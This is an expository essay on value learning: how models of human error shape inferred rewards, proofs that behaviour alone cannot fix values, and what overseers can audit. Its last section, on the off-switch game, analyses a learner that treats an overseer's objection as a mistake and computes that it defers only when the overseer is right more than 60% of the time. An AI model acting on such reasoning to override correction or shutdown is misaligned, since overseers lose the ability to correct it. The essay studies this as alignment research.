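# Whether more flexible human models make learned values harder for overseers to audit

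## Learned values, models of human error and what an audit checks

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from what they do, instead of having a programmer specify a goal in advance. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two answers, a correction, or an attempt to switch the machine off. A system that learns this way, called a value learner, turns the evidence into a reward, which is a numerical score for how much a person values an outcome. It then acts to raise the score or supplies the score to train another system.

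Nobody observes a reward directly, and many different values fit any given stretch of behavior, so a system needs something besides the behavior to choose among them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. A system that records the purchase has reason to treat it as a mistake only if it also has prior information that Ben hates anchovies.

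A human model is an assumption about how a person's reward relates to their behavior, including their errors. The simplest human model assumes that people always choose what is best for them, which no one does. Researchers have therefore added terms for the ways people go wrong, such as procrastination, overconfidence, or a habit of taking whatever comes first on a list. Each added term lets the model fit real behavior more closely, but it also adds another way to dismiss a choice as a mistake when it conflicts with the estimated values. A wrong estimate of someone's values might then survive a good deal of contrary behavior, which would make it harder for an auditor to catch. A model without these terms is easy to read but can be badly wrong about the same person.

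### Two routes from behavior to reward

The older route is inverse reinforcement learning. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a method that starts with a description of a situation (its possible states, the available actions, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a record of what someone did there. The method then searches for the reward that would make those actions sensible. For driving, the record would be an expert driver's control signals. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assigns each candidate reward a probability before seeing any data, called a prior, and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as the record shows. That second probability comes from the human model, not from the record.

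Chatbot developers used the other approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model (a neural network that scores answers) to those choices, and tune the language model to score well. Lambert notes that reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning share a high-level problem, although researchers often treat them as separate fields. The human model is easier to overlook in RLHF because it is part of the formula that the reward model's training minimizes.

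Predicting human behavior perfectly would only let a value learner imitate people, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains in the essay *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). To do better than the person, the system also needs some account of which parts of the behavior were mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every cigarette and still wrongly infer that the person wants to keep smoking.

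### The softmax rule and the comparison rule

Most value learners use some form of the softmax choice rule, which the field also calls Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account of reward learning on it. For a person choosing option c from a set of options, where r stands for reward, the rule is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · r(option)) over all the options]

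The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. If two options differ in reward by one unit, the person picks the better one about 52% of the time at β = 0.1, about 73% at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues apply this rule to a wide range of human behavior. They treat a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown, a comparison as a choice between two options, and pressing the off switch as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

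With only two options and β set to 1, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley-Terry rule, the standard human model in RLHF:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The same rule is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking A to the chance of picking B. The log-odds equal r(A) − r(B), the difference in reward. As Lambert points out, only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Doubling β and halving all the rewards also leaves the predictions unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences but acts on them unreliably, or has weak preferences and acts on them reliably. Practitioners mostly avoid the issue by fixing β in advance.

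Early RLHF already contained one more error term. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare video clips one to two seconds long, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that raters make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other, whereas under the plain rule the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

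### How much freedom the human model has

A rigid human model has few or fixed error terms, while a flexible one has many adjustable terms or a planning process that the system learns from data. Three degrees of flexibility recur in the literature, and they differ in how they let the system interpret a piece of evidence.

With a single rationality parameter, β, the human model can weaken evidence but cannot reverse it. If someone picks A more often than B, any positive β gives A the higher reward, and β only affects how much higher. Getting β wrong still does damage. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in small grid worlds that paired four true values of β with four assumed ones, and finds it better to underestimate a demonstrator's rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

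The parameter β cannot represent errors that consistently go in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Someone who models the student's errors as random noise around good choices has no reason to conclude that the student meant to finish earlier rather than later, because the noise is equally likely to push either way. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces how the person really behaves.

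The next degree is a set of named biases, each with a bias parameter, an adjustable number for one systematic error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) build such a set by altering the standard planning equation one term at a time. The equation values a situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. One parameter models optimism by inflating the probability of good outcomes. Another models the illusion of control by making chance events look more predictable than they are. Others set how heavily the person weighs losses, how many steps ahead they look, and how steeply they discount the future. In their simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give worse estimates than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the prior.

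Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the first two degrees with one example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. Their rigid human model allows for noise around optimal choice. Their flexible one also allows for hyperbolic discounting, where someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if both dates were a month off. Under the rigid model, six days of waiting make it nearly certain that Alice does not care about the task, since an optimal person who cared would have started at once. When she then does the work, the estimate moves sharply back towards where it began, because only high noise can now explain the whole sequence. The flexible model never assigns high probability to her not caring. The added parameter makes the inference more cautious in this case, which is a reason not to assume that flexibility always hides things.

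*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) falls between these two degrees. It keeps one kind of parameter but lets it vary from comparison to comparison. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the higher that estimate, the lower the β for that comparison and the less it counts in training. This weighting can overturn a majority. In the default setup, three of every four labels favored the biased answer, and models trained with the adjustment still picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. The test questions had answer keys, so the researchers could check whether the choices given less weight were in fact wrong. They also needed the keys because, for some types of bias, the detector tended to rate unbiased choices as more likely to be biased, and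 they reversed its estimates after checking 20 labeled examples per type. There is no answer key to check against when a person's preference is itself in doubt.

In the most flexible approach, the system learns the planning process as well as the reward. Shah and colleagues use a neural network that takes a description of the world and a reward and outputs behavior, and they fit its weights to the demonstrator. Nobody has to list the biases beforehand, which matters because psychologists have surely not found them all. But a network that can link any reward to any behavior can fit the data with any reward, including the exact opposite of the true one (a general impossibility proof supports this). Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the rewards on some tasks are already known.

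### Reading, testing and contesting

An overseer is a person or body responsible for auditing a value learner, which means checking its conclusions. An audit involves three separate tasks, and a more flexible human model may affect each differently.

Reading means finding out what the system has inferred. A flexible human model with named biases gives the overseer more numbers to read, but some of them have a plain meaning, such as how strongly a person favors the first option. A rigid model would have hidden that bias in the reward. A learned planner is harder to read because its equivalent of a bias is a pattern spread across network weights.

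A system can predict a person's behavior accurately while being wrong about their values, so predictive accuracy is a weaker test of learned values than it seems. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal but makes small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily do worse.

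Better tests measure how many different rewards would fit equally well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for language models, whose outputs take the place of a person's choices. They give each component of the reward a prior centered on zero, apply the Bradley-Terry rule, and use the width of the resulting distribution as a measure of ambiguity. They then insert irrelevant keywords to check for false confidence, and train a model on the inferred reward to compare it with one trained on the true reward. They keep their version of the rationality parameter fixed throughout. The width therefore measures how many rewards fit under one human model, so an auditor who doubts that model learns nothing from a narrow distribution.

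To contest a label, the overseer or the person who made the choice says that what the system marked as a mistake was deliberate. A rigid human model gives them almost no labels to dispute, because it treats all departures from the estimated reward as the same kind of noise. A model with named biases at least gives them something specific to dispute. Whether their objection has any effect depends on how the system treats it as evidence.

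All three jobs depend on distinguishing sound inference from rationalization. Explaining away means lowering belief in one cause of a behavior because another cause would account for it, and it is often right. In a famous experiment that Horter and colleagues describe, most people judge it more probable that a woman named Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be true, so it is fair to call the answer a bias. Rationalizing means attributing awkward behavior to bias when the evidence does not favor that explanation over its rivals.

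Unlike deception, rationalizing needs no intent. A deceptive system would hold one estimate of a person's values and report another, so an overseer could hope to catch it by comparing the report with the internal state. A system that rationalizes may report exactly what its fitting procedure computed from its starting assumptions, and an overseer making the same comparison would then find no lie.

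### A person who picks the first option

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Someone chooses between A and B many times, always with A first on the list, and picks A 80% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Under the plain Bradley-Terry rule that is the whole story, and A is worth 1.386 more than B. (With the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assume, the same record implies a larger difference, 1.609, because some of the picks of B now count as slips. An error term can strengthen a conclusion as well as weaken it.)

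Now add one bias parameter for the pull of the first position:

log-odds of picking A = value difference + first-position bias = 1.386

This single equation has two unknowns, so different combinations of value difference and bias fit it. A value difference of 1.386 with no bias fits. A value difference of 0 with a bias of 1.386 also fits, and describes a person who doesn't care and takes whatever is on top. So does a value difference of −1 with a bias of 2.386, which describes someone who prefers B but usually takes A because it is on top. All three predict that the person chooses A 80% of the time. The value difference is therefore not identifiable. Under these assumptions, even unlimited choices with A on top would determine only the sum of the value difference and the bias, though reversing the order of the options would help separate them.

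An assistant that acted on the third pair would give this person B, even though they chose the other option four times out of five. The rationality parameter alone could not have produced this result.

In a Bayesian value learner the prior does the splitting. Give the value difference a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and give the bias a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The number s expresses how large a first-position bias the designers thought plausible before looking at the person. Write v for the value difference, so that the bias is 1.386 − v. The most probable split is the one that makes v² + (1.386 − v)²/s² as small as possible, and solving for v gives

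inferred value difference = 1.386 / (1 + s²)

For normal distributions, this is also the average estimate. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of s/√(1 + s²), which we can use to calculate the probability that the person values A more than B.

| s, the spread of the bias prior | Inferred value difference | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Probability that the person values A more |
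|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 56% |

The behavior is the same in every row, but the model attributes almost all of it to preference at s = 0.1 and nearly all of it to a bias at s = 3. The first row shows the danger of a rigid model. If the person is actually indifferent and simply takes the top item, the estimate is wrong but has little uncertainty, and the true value is almost fourteen standard deviations away. The last row's estimate has a wide margin of uncertainty, but an overseer who sees only the figure 0.14 misses that margin and may conclude that the person hardly cares.

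The data do little to settle s. A log-odds of 1.386 is only about one and a half times as probable under s = 1 as under s = 3, and it is nearly as probable under s = 0.1 as under s = 1. Records from many unrelated pairs would show how widely the log-odds vary, but that variation again mixes the spread of values with the spread of biases, and separating them requires assuming one of the two. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for one kind of fixed bias, where the probability that a person is biased stays exactly at its prior value however long one watches.

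Richer models show the same dependence. Evans and colleagues fitted theirs to a simulated diner who ended up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. Because the model allowed for temptation by a nearby treat, it assigned probability 0.59 to the diner preferring the cafe. That figure rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability that the diner's choices were very noisy. A version without the temptation term inferred a preference for donuts. Both readings are defensible, and the result depends partly on an assumption about noise that no one would think to check when asking what a person likes to eat.

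Position biases of this kind occur in current preference data, at least where language models stand in for human raters. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for such AI judges, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. The direction of the bias varies, though. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three models leaned towards the second answer, one of them choosing it over 60% of the time, while human raters chose it almost exactly half the time on the same randomly ordered pairs. Individual raters could still lean in opposite directions, but this average gives no evidence of a large shared bias. A designer who set s from the behavior of AI judges and applied it to those human raters would probably be discounting real preferences.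 An overseer checking the result has to ask for s and the evidence behind it, because neither can be recovered from the learned value difference.

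## Proofs about what behavior alone can settle

Reversing the order of the options looked like a way to separate values from bias in the person who picks the first item. Suppose the person picks A 80% of the time when it is at the top, as before, and 60% of the time when it is at the bottom. The log-odds of picking A are then 1.386 and 0.405. If reversing the order changes the sign of the bias but leaves the value difference the same, the value difference plus the bias is 1.386, and the value difference minus the bias is 0.405. The only solution is a value difference of 0.896 and a first-position bias of 0.490.

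But the experiment only measured how much position affects this person's choices. Calling that effect a "bias" was an assumption built into the equation. Perhaps the person likes taking the top item, because it saves reading or because a friend put the list in order. In that case the 0.490 belongs in the reward, and the person made no mistake. Both accounts predict the same choices, as does a third in which both numbers are negative and the person tends to pick whatever they value less. The third account is implausible, but no record of choices can rule it out.

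Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem remains even when a system knows everything a person would ever do.

### Any reward fits any behavior

The setting has a list of states, the actions available, a rule for where each action leads, and a starting state. A reward R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π gives the action the person would take in every state, including states that never come up. A planner p is a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy, so it is a complete human model, covering the person's good sense as well as their forgetfulness and overconfidence. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy when p(R) = π.

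Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the value learner knows the environment and the whole policy exactly. Watching for longer would add nothing, since the system can already predict every action. All that remains is to split the policy into a planner and a reward, and here is the theorem:

For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π no matter what reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for any reward R. The proof is trivial, as the paper notes, but it shows that fitting the behavior puts no restriction on the reward. For example, some planner combined with a reward that is highest when patients suffer would correctly predict every shift of a nurse who has looked after the sick for thirty years.

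An assistant might still hope to hedge by choosing something tolerable under every reward the person could have. A bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals limits that hope. Define the regret of a policy as the expected total reward of the best policy minus the expected total reward of this one, and let D be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward. Then, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which

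regret ≥ D / 2

An assistant that knows nothing about the person cannot guarantee a regret below half of D, the worst possible regret. Suppose D occurs under a reward R. Changing the sign of R turns the best policy into the worst. The assistant's regret under R is the distance from its total reward to the highest possible total, and its regret under −R is the distance from that same total to the lowest. The two distances add up to D, so at least one of them is half of D or more. For example, if two options are worth 1 and −1, D is 2, and an assistant that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever option is the good one.

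Researchers already knew of other, less serious ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behavior is optimal. Several rewards may make the same behavior optimal in one environment, but watching an optimal person in enough different environments distinguishes them. The planner-reward ambiguity remains however many environments are used, because a strange enough planner can make a wrong reward fit the person's behavior in all of them.

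In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The left side is undefined without a prior over planners, P(p). In the calculation about the first-listed option, the number s was a simple version of this prior, and the data did little to determine it there either.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

No Free Lunch theorems like this one hold because they allow absurd hypotheses on equal terms with sensible ones. They seldom worry anyone for long, since the standard remedy is a prior that favors simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that such a prior does not rule out a planner that connects a kind nurse to a cruel reward, however contrived that planner seems.

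The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. It then constructs three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs from the policy itself.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What an overseer would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The person wants exactly what they do and never errs |
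| Both signs reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The person dislikes everything they do and errs at every step |

All of these pairs reproduce the policy exactly. In the greedy pair, for instance, only the action the person takes has a reward of 1, so a planner that selects the highest-reward action selects that one. An overseer could easily read any of these rewards, so readability is not a sign that a reward is true. The greedy and indifferent pairs also illustrate opposite dangers in value learning. The greedy pair has the most rigid human model possible, with no room for error, while the indifferent pair attributes none of the person's behavior to values.

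The degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs that fit a person's policy. If the shortest program for that policy were a million bits long (an invented figure), no compatible pair could be much shorter, because adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible pair into a program for the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few instructions, such as a loop that looks for the largest number, so it might be a million and a hundred bits long.

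A second result concerns the pair we would consider correct, whatever that is. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p does. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the flipped pair fits the same behavior, and it costs only the few instructions needed to change two signs. For every sensible account of what someone wants, there is an equally accurate account of about the same complexity in which they want the exact opposite.

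Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Penalizing running time as well as length may not exclude the degenerate pairs, because they need not be slow. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, since it never uses the reward. A naive greedy planner would have to run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can skip that. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because every degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the other half can meet this requirement.

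### How far the simplicity argument goes

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and everything else takes pages, and the argument would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann handle this by calling a language reasonable if the operations they use, such as flipping signs or building a reward from a policy, add at most c bits, for some c that we consider small enough. The propositions then follow. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the results hold only for those who accept the condition. Requiring a loop and a sign change to be short seems mild to me, and most working programming languages meet that requirement.

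Pairs of "about the same complexity" can also get very different weights under a simplicity prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit. If flipping both signs adds ten bits, the flipped pair starts with roughly a thousandth of the original's weight. But the proof doesn't settle which pair is simpler, so the ten bits could as easily count against the correct one.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favor the degenerate pairs over it. Their reasons are mostly qualitative. First, human biases are intricate, and a correct planner has to include a great many of their details. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments about what is rational vary. American and Indian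 participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle after hearing an argument for the other side. Third, philosophers and economists have not found a simple rule that turns behavior into values, despite looking for a very long time.

This argument has a gap, because the intricacy of the correct pair matters only if something shorter produces the same behavior, and perhaps nothing does. If people act by running something like the correct planner on something like the correct reward, then the shortest program for the policy would be that pair. The degenerate pairs contain the policy as a component, so they would contain the correct pair plus some extra code, and would be slightly longer. Everything the paper proves is consistent with this possibility.

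The argument may also prove too much, because a parallel argument would imply that simplicity doesn't help in finding the laws of nature, a conclusion few people accept. In this parallel, the laws of nature replace the planner, and the initial state of the universe replaces the reward. An empty initial state, together with a law that specifies all of history, fits all the evidence and is barely longer than the shortest program for that history.

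The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, though. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice does matter for values, because an assistant that acts on R does the opposite of one that acts on −R. Physicists can also set up a new initial state in a laboratory and see what happens, but a policy already covers what the person would do in every state, so there is no experiment left to run.

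The paper's point about biases can also be made more precise. A correct pair determines, for each state, how far the person's action falls short of the best one. A program for the pair therefore has to encode both the policy and these shortfalls. If the shortfalls are hard to compute from the policy, the correct pair is longer than the policy by about the length of the missing information. The disagreements between cultures are some evidence that the shortfalls are hard to compute, since people who see the same behavior reach different conclusions about them.

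That makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. A simplicity prior might still find the right values, but there is no good argument that it would. The shortest program for a human being also may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. If it had a dozen interacting parts, someone would still have to decide which of them count as what the person wants.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must be using something besides the behavior they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational conduct that nobody could deduce from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat things as having beliefs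 and desires because it helps us predict them. The purpose here is to learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them.

Value learners rely on many such assumptions. One is that the rationality parameter β is positive, which excludes the pair with both signs reversed. Another is the spread s of the bias prior. A third is that we can believe what people say about themselves. When a smoker says "I wish I could quit", the sentence is one more piece of behavior, and every compatible planner, including the degenerate ones, outputs it at that moment. It becomes evidence about values only if we also assume, as most of us would, that people tend to report their wishes truthfully.

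Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would still need a normative assumption to infer her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house of kings and tens and calls against an opponent who is betting as if he had an even stronger hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other but lead to the same call. If we could read her decision procedure as a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from the opponent's manner and calls when they are bad. That would settle which reward she has, provided that the variable named "probability of winning" really represents her probability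 of winning. Nobody has labeled the variables in a brain, so we would have to assume what they represent.

All compatible pairs predict the person's behavior perfectly, so an overseer can never expose a bad normative assumption by testing predictions on new behavior. The overseer has to examine the assumption directly, by finding out where it came from and what the learned reward would have been under a different, equally defensible assumption.

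The flexibility of the human model affects how hard its normative assumptions are to audit. If people really follow the softmax rule with a fixed β, unlimited data determine the reward up to changes that leave the ranking of all policies the same. The main normative assumption of this rigid model is that departures from the best action are noise. A learned planner's assumptions can't be stated so briefly. In one version of Shah and colleagues' method, the network starts out as a noisily rational planner and then adapts to the person's behavior, so what counts as a mistake depends partly on where training began. An overseer could reasonably ask about a prior, but would have to know a good deal about the system to ask about initial weights.

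### A human model that is simple and wrong

A one-line assumption is easy to audit but may be false. Suppose a shop shows people manipulative advertisements and records what they buy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare several readings of such a case. In one, the customers are rational throughout and want the product. In another, their values never changed, and the advertisements made them act against those values. A human model that assumes people are always rational cannot represent the second reading, so a system that uses it must conclude that the customers are getting what they want.

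Steinhardt and Evans describe less sinister cases, many of which have nothing to do with bias in the usual sense. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and the human model assumes that people know all the relevant facts, the system infers that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting and resetting a password, the system may infer that they like resetting passwords. When a pilot hits back by reflex at a passenger who attacks him, whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on how the software that labels the video defines an action. Adding a parameter for procrastination or optimism to the human model would not fix any of these problems.

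More data may not help either. A system that concludes that the person with the 99 boring days enjoys boring work will also predict that they would ignore a shortcut to the goal, but observation can show that this prediction is wrong. The smoker is a harder case. In Steinhardt and Evans's version, Bob would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available, so standard methods would wrongly conclude that he values smoking even if they had unlimited hypothetical scenarios to learn from. What we know about addiction makes us doubt that conclusion, and our doubt relies on a normative assumption.

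Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize how wrong a human model can be before the inferred values become too inaccurate. Let g be the way the person really gets from reward to behavior, and f the human model that the system uses. If the person's true reward is R*, the system observes the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to the difference between f and g if every R′ that the system could infer this way is close enough to R*. The paper considers two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, while the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

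Under the weaker standard, the exact condition for the softmax rule is that the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions more often than any others. Someone who usually does the best thing and otherwise acts at random meets this condition, although they don't follow the softmax rule. Under the stronger standard, the only error the rule tolerates is a wrong value of β. This doesn't conflict with the grid-world tests in which a wrong β did damage, because these results assume unlimited data. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

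The person with the first-position bias has a value difference of 0.896 and a bias of 0.490, so they pick A more often than B in both orders, and a rigid model that ignores position still identifies the better option. If the value difference were 0.3, they would pick A only 45% of the time when it was at the bottom, and the rigid model would wrongly rank B higher there. The rigid model therefore ranks the options correctly as long as the bias is smaller than the preference it distorts. It fails the stronger standard even in the first case, because the learned reward would make choosing A look much more valuable when A is on top.

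### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, because a same-or-different standard cannot separate a small error from a large one. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so we would expect an error of roughly 0.5 from picking a reward at random.

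One of their theorems concerns the discount rate, the factor by which a person scales down a reward for each step of waiting. If a system assumes a discount rate that differs at all from the person's real one, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers optimal behavior, the softmax rule and most other human models with exponential discounting, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

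Their explanation, illustrated here with numbers, uses three places. A person can go straight to a destination or take a longer route with two legs. The person's true discount rate is 0.90, so a reward on the second leg counts for 90% of its face value. The direct route is worth 8 to them, the first leg of the long route 0 and the second leg 10. The long route is therefore worth 0 + 0.90 × 10 = 9, which is 1 more than the direct route. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, they take the long route 73% of the time.

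The system correctly infers a lead of 1 from the 73%, but it assumes a discount rate of 0.95. Any reward that gives the long route a lead of 1 at that rate fits the 73% perfectly.

| Reward | First leg | Second leg | Direct route | Long route's lead at 0.95 | Long route's lead at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0 | 10 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Candidate X | 0 | 10 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candidate Y | −85.5 | 100 | 8.5 | 1 | −4 |

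Candidate X is nearly right. Candidate Y describes someone who suffers badly on the first leg for the sake of a huge payoff on the second. The costs and benefits balance at 0.95, but at the person's real rate of 0.90 the balance tips and Y favors the direct route by a wide margin. No amount of watching the person choose between these routes separates X from Y. Bringing the assumed rate closer to the true one doesn't remove the problem either. With a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the same reversal needs entries about fifty times as large. (Using 0.95 consistently, in planning as well as in learning, is no escape in general. The theorem covers that case too, with different numbers.)

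Y is a strange reward, and a sensible prior would all but exclude it. If each entry had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the second leg would be ten standard deviations from the mean. The theorem is therefore much less alarming for a system with a reasonable prior and a small error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, where one bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee, and that restricting the set of rewards could help. But the restricted set must still include the true reward. Some people, such as medical students, do accept years of misery for a large payoff later, and a prior that excludes Y would exclude their rewards too. The paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for the hyperbolic discounting of procrastinators.

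Errors about how the world works cause a similar problem. Suppose a person walks on slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to land them straight to the right or on either diagonal, and the system assumes that every step goes where they aim it. A reward of 1 for all three landings and a reward of −1 for landing straight and 2 for each diagonal both average 1 on slippery ground, so the person behaves identically under either. On firm ground, the first rewards going right and the second penalizes it. Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake of this kind, however small, again rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. The walk to the closed cafe is a similar everyday case, since there too the system is wrong about how the person thinks the world works.

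They also show that a small error in the observed behavior can hide a large error in the reward, for any human model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward. In the simplest case, two people are nearly indifferent between A and B, but one picks A 50.5% of the time and the other picks it 49.5% of the time. Their rewards are opposites, but it would take many thousands of choices to tell them apart. Confusing the two does little harm because both preferences are so weak. But the theorem also covers rewards of any fixed size, so normalizing the reward does not remove the difficulty. Hong and colleagues get more favorable error bounds by making stronger assumptions about how the fit varies with the reward.

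In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their third and longest paper, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone can make a human model flexible enough to eliminate misspecification outside very narrow domains, since a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. An online summary of their first paper, also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the results on discount rates and on how the world works should apply to human models that a system learns from data too. A learned planner can therefore still be slightly wrong, and it has more ways to fit the behavior with the wrong reward.

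The same summary includes a lemma that if the way a person actually acts leaves their values too ambiguous for even a system with the correct human model to recover, no incorrect model can reliably recover them either. A rigid model may still return a single confident answer, but the confidence comes from its assumptions.

The proofs don't show how often these failures happen. The impossibility theorem allows every planner, and the misspecification theorems allow nearly every reward, but a working system uses only a few of each, chosen by people who know something about human beings. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how real people's rewards are distributed and which of the rewards that fit the behavior a given training method tends to pick. The proofs also don't include an overseer. Almost anyone who read the table would find Candidate Y odd, and a person whose assistant kept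 sending them the wrong way would presumably complain.

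## When a learner treats an overseer's objection as an error

An overseer's objection is also behavior, so a learner whose human model allows for mistakes may treat it as a mistake. The learner can then dismiss an objection to its conclusions for the same reason it dismisses a purchase that doesn't fit them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot with one available action. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. It aims to maximize the person's reward but doesn't know whether the action would raise or lower that reward. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both possibilities, because the person will allow the action if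 it is good and stop it if it is bad.

With a fallible person the result depends on how fallible. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, switching off is worth 0, and the overseer judges any action correctly with probability q. Then

value of acting = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

value of deferring = 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4

The learner therefore defers only if q is above 0.6. Deferring is worth 0.4 if the overseer is right 80% of the time, which is twice as much as acting, but only 0.1 if the overseer is right half the time.

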